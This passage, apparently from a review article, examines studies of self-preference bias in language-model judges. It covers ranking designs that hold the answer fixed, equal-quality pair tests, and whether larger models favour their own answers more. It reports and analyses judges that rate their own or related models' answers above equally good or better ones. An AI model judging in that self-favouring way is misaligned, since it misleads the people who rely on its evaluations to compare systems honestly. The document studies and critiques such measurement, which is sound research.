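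The opposite error occurs when the judge's wrong answers are more convincing than the substitutes. A strong model may make a mistake only at the end of an otherwise sound argument, while a weak model's answer may be nonsense throughout. Any judge would then prefer the strong model's answer. Roytburg and colleagues show that judges and their substitutes have similar win rates overall (a correlation of 0.85), but this doesn't guarantee that two answers to the same question are equally convincing. Verdicts from third-party judges would be a better check.

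Mistaken gold judgments can also produce an excess, much as mistaken human votes can inflate the equal-opportunity score. Suppose a gold panel marks a set of cases as defeats for a perfect judge, but the judge's answer was really better in 30% of them and the substitute was really better in 10%. The judge would correctly choose its own answer in 30% of cases and the substitute in 10%, an excess of 20 points without any self-preference. Strong judges are again the most exposed to this error. An answer key reduces the problem, but the open-ended tasks relied on verdicts from other models.

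Roytburg and colleagues also measured judges' uncertainty as the entropy of their verdicts. Judges that were uncertain about their own wrong answers were about equally uncertain about substitutes, with a correlation of 0.85. They take this to suggest that self-preference does not drive the uncertainty. But entropy does not show which answer a judge favours. If a judge gives its own answer a 70% chance of winning in one comparison and the substitute a 30% chance in another, the entropy is the same in both, even though the judge favours its own answer by 40 points.

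### Holding the answer fixed and changing the judge

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* compares different judges' opinions of the same answer. Eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen team, answered 620 questions that practising US doctors had submitted to a medical information service. Each model then ranked all eight answers from 1 (best) to 8, without seeing who had written them. The main measure is

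answer rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

If the other judges place an answer fifth on average and its author places it third, the bias is 2 positions. The quality of the answer cancels out because every judge ranks the same text. A judge's general severity doesn't affect the bias either, because every judge must assign the same eight ranks. Severity did affect the numerical scores. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a 0-to-5 scale than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 positions higher.

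The bias averaged 1.22 positions (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26) and ranged from 0.32 for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average was similar (1.26) when judges ranked the answers to 100 of the questions without a list of criteria.

The measured bias differs between judges partly because a judge has less room to overrate its own answers when the other judges already rank them highly. The other judges gave Claude Opus 5's answers an average rank of about 2.0, so its bias could be at most about 1 position. Opus ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers, which gave it an average rank of about 1.04 and a bias of 0.97. The other judges gave Sol's answers an average rank of about 4.7, which left room for a much larger bias. The results therefore do not show that Sol favours itself more strongly than Opus does.

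The researchers also compared judges by family. Judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. The paper treats this as inconclusive because the average includes each model's verdict on its own answer. But the two published averages are enough for a rough separation. Let a be the advantage an answer gets from its author and c the advantage it gets from the other model in the family, both relative to judges from other families. If the family figure weights the two equally, then

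(a + c) / 2 = 1.27 and a − c/7 = 1.22

The second equation holds because the other family member is one of the seven outside judges. The solution is a ≈ 1.39 and c ≈ 1.16, so a model favoured a related model's answer almost as much as its own, with a difference of only about a quarter of a position. Shared style, beliefs or standards within a family explain this more easily than a judge's recognition of its own work, unless models also recognise and favour the work of related models.

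In a further test on 200 questions, the researchers attached the writer's name to every answer. The average bias fell from 1.24 to 1.15 positions, or by about 8%, so self-preference was slightly weaker with the names shown than with them hidden. The paper's discussion is easy to misread here, because it cites the 8% as evidence that hiding names would remove little of the bias.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Chae and colleagues that judges raised their scores for texts labelled as their own. But those labels directly identified the judge as the author, whereas a model may not recognize "GPT-5.6 Sol" as its own name. A judge that sees eight names may also respond to the models' reputations. After correction for testing eight judges, only the decrease for Claude Opus 5 was statistically significant.

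The same models also ranked 200 simulated consultations, in which each had played the doctor. The bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions, and did not clearly change with the length of the conversation.

Every judge shows self-preference under this design, but only about half of the combinations do under the matched-answer baseline. The two designs use different models and tasks, and they also control for different factors. Holding the answer fixed cancels out its quality but leaves the effect of shared belief fully in place, so a model may rank its own answer highly because it still agrees with the treatment it recommended or with how much detail it included. The other judges' average also does not establish medical quality. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so in some cases the model that wrote an answer may have been right to rank it higher.

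### Equal-quality pairs without human labels

Another approach is to compare only answers that seem equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models answer 100 AlpacaEval instructions. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. The method needs no human gold judgments, but it depends on these two models' scores.

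Each judge compared its own answer with equally good answers by others, in both orders. It also compared pairs of other models' answers, one of which served as the target:

bias = share of pairs in which it picks its own answer both times − share in which it picks the target both times

Of the 20 models, eight clearly favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no reliable bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the largest positive bias, 30.7 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest negative bias, −22.9 points.

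Subtracting the baseline, as Yang and colleagues define it, cannot remove a judge's general preference for a certain style or length, although they argue that it does. Every pair of other models' answers enters the baseline twice, once with each answer as the target. The judge can consistently pick only one of them, so the baseline is always half the share of pairs on which it gives the same verdict in both orders. A judge that is consistent on 80% of pairs has a baseline of 40%, whatever its preferences. If it prefers bullet points and also writes in them, it will choose its own answers more often than that.

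The subtraction corrects for position bias. A negative result like Claude's could mean that the judge is biased against its own answers or that it favors a quality the other models' answers had more of.

The matching on quality is also approximate. The two scoring models' scores for the same answer differed by more than 0.25 in over half of all cases, so a difference of 0.25 is within their disagreement. To check the matches, three human experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality. Yang and colleagues had selected difficult pairs, and the experts agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of them.

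The bias fell by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models when the prompt asked the judge to compare relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity before deciding. LongCat had the largest reduction, 69.9%.

### Why studies disagree about larger models

Some studies find more self-preference in larger models and others find less, often because they average over different questions. The DBG score of Chen, Wang and colleagues covers all questions. Before any rewriting, the smaller model had the higher score in all four model pairs in their style experiment. Chen, Wei and colleagues looked only at questions the judge got wrong and found that stronger models were more biased on mathematics and factual knowledge.

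Both results can be true of the same models, as two invented judges show:

| | Small judge | Large judge |
|---|---|---|
| Its own answer is worse | 60% of questions | 10% of questions |
| Picks its own answer when it is worse | 50% | 80% |
| Rejects its own answer when it is better | 50% | 5% |
| Win rate minus true rate, all questions | 10 points | 3.5 points |

The small judge chooses at random, which gives its many bad answers undeserved credit. The large judge almost always favors its own bad answers, but it produces so few that they hardly affect the average.

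The matched-answer baseline changes the picture again. Roytburg and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models of six sizes on AlpacaEval against the same rival, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct:

| Qwen2.5 judge | Average probability for its own worse answer | Excess over substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7B | 35.8% | 3.3 points |
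| 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The larger judges chose their own worse answers less often, so even a study limited to those cases would have made them look less biased. But the rate at which they chose other models' worse answers fell further, so the gap between the two rates grew with size.

This does not establish that larger models are better at recognising their own work. A judge must be able to tell answers apart to show an excess, because one that picks at random gives every answer a 50% chance. Larger models' mistakes may also be more convincing than the substitutes, and the gold judgment may be wrong about them more often.

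Yang and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's ability and its bias. Among their three Llama models, the bias became more negative with size, from −0.1 points at 3 billion parameters to −15.1 at 70 billion. The researchers compared answers of similar quality, not the judge's mistakes, and included many model families, so training differences could easily hide an effect of size. A fairer test would compare small and large models from one family on questions that both got wrong, with the same substitutes for each.
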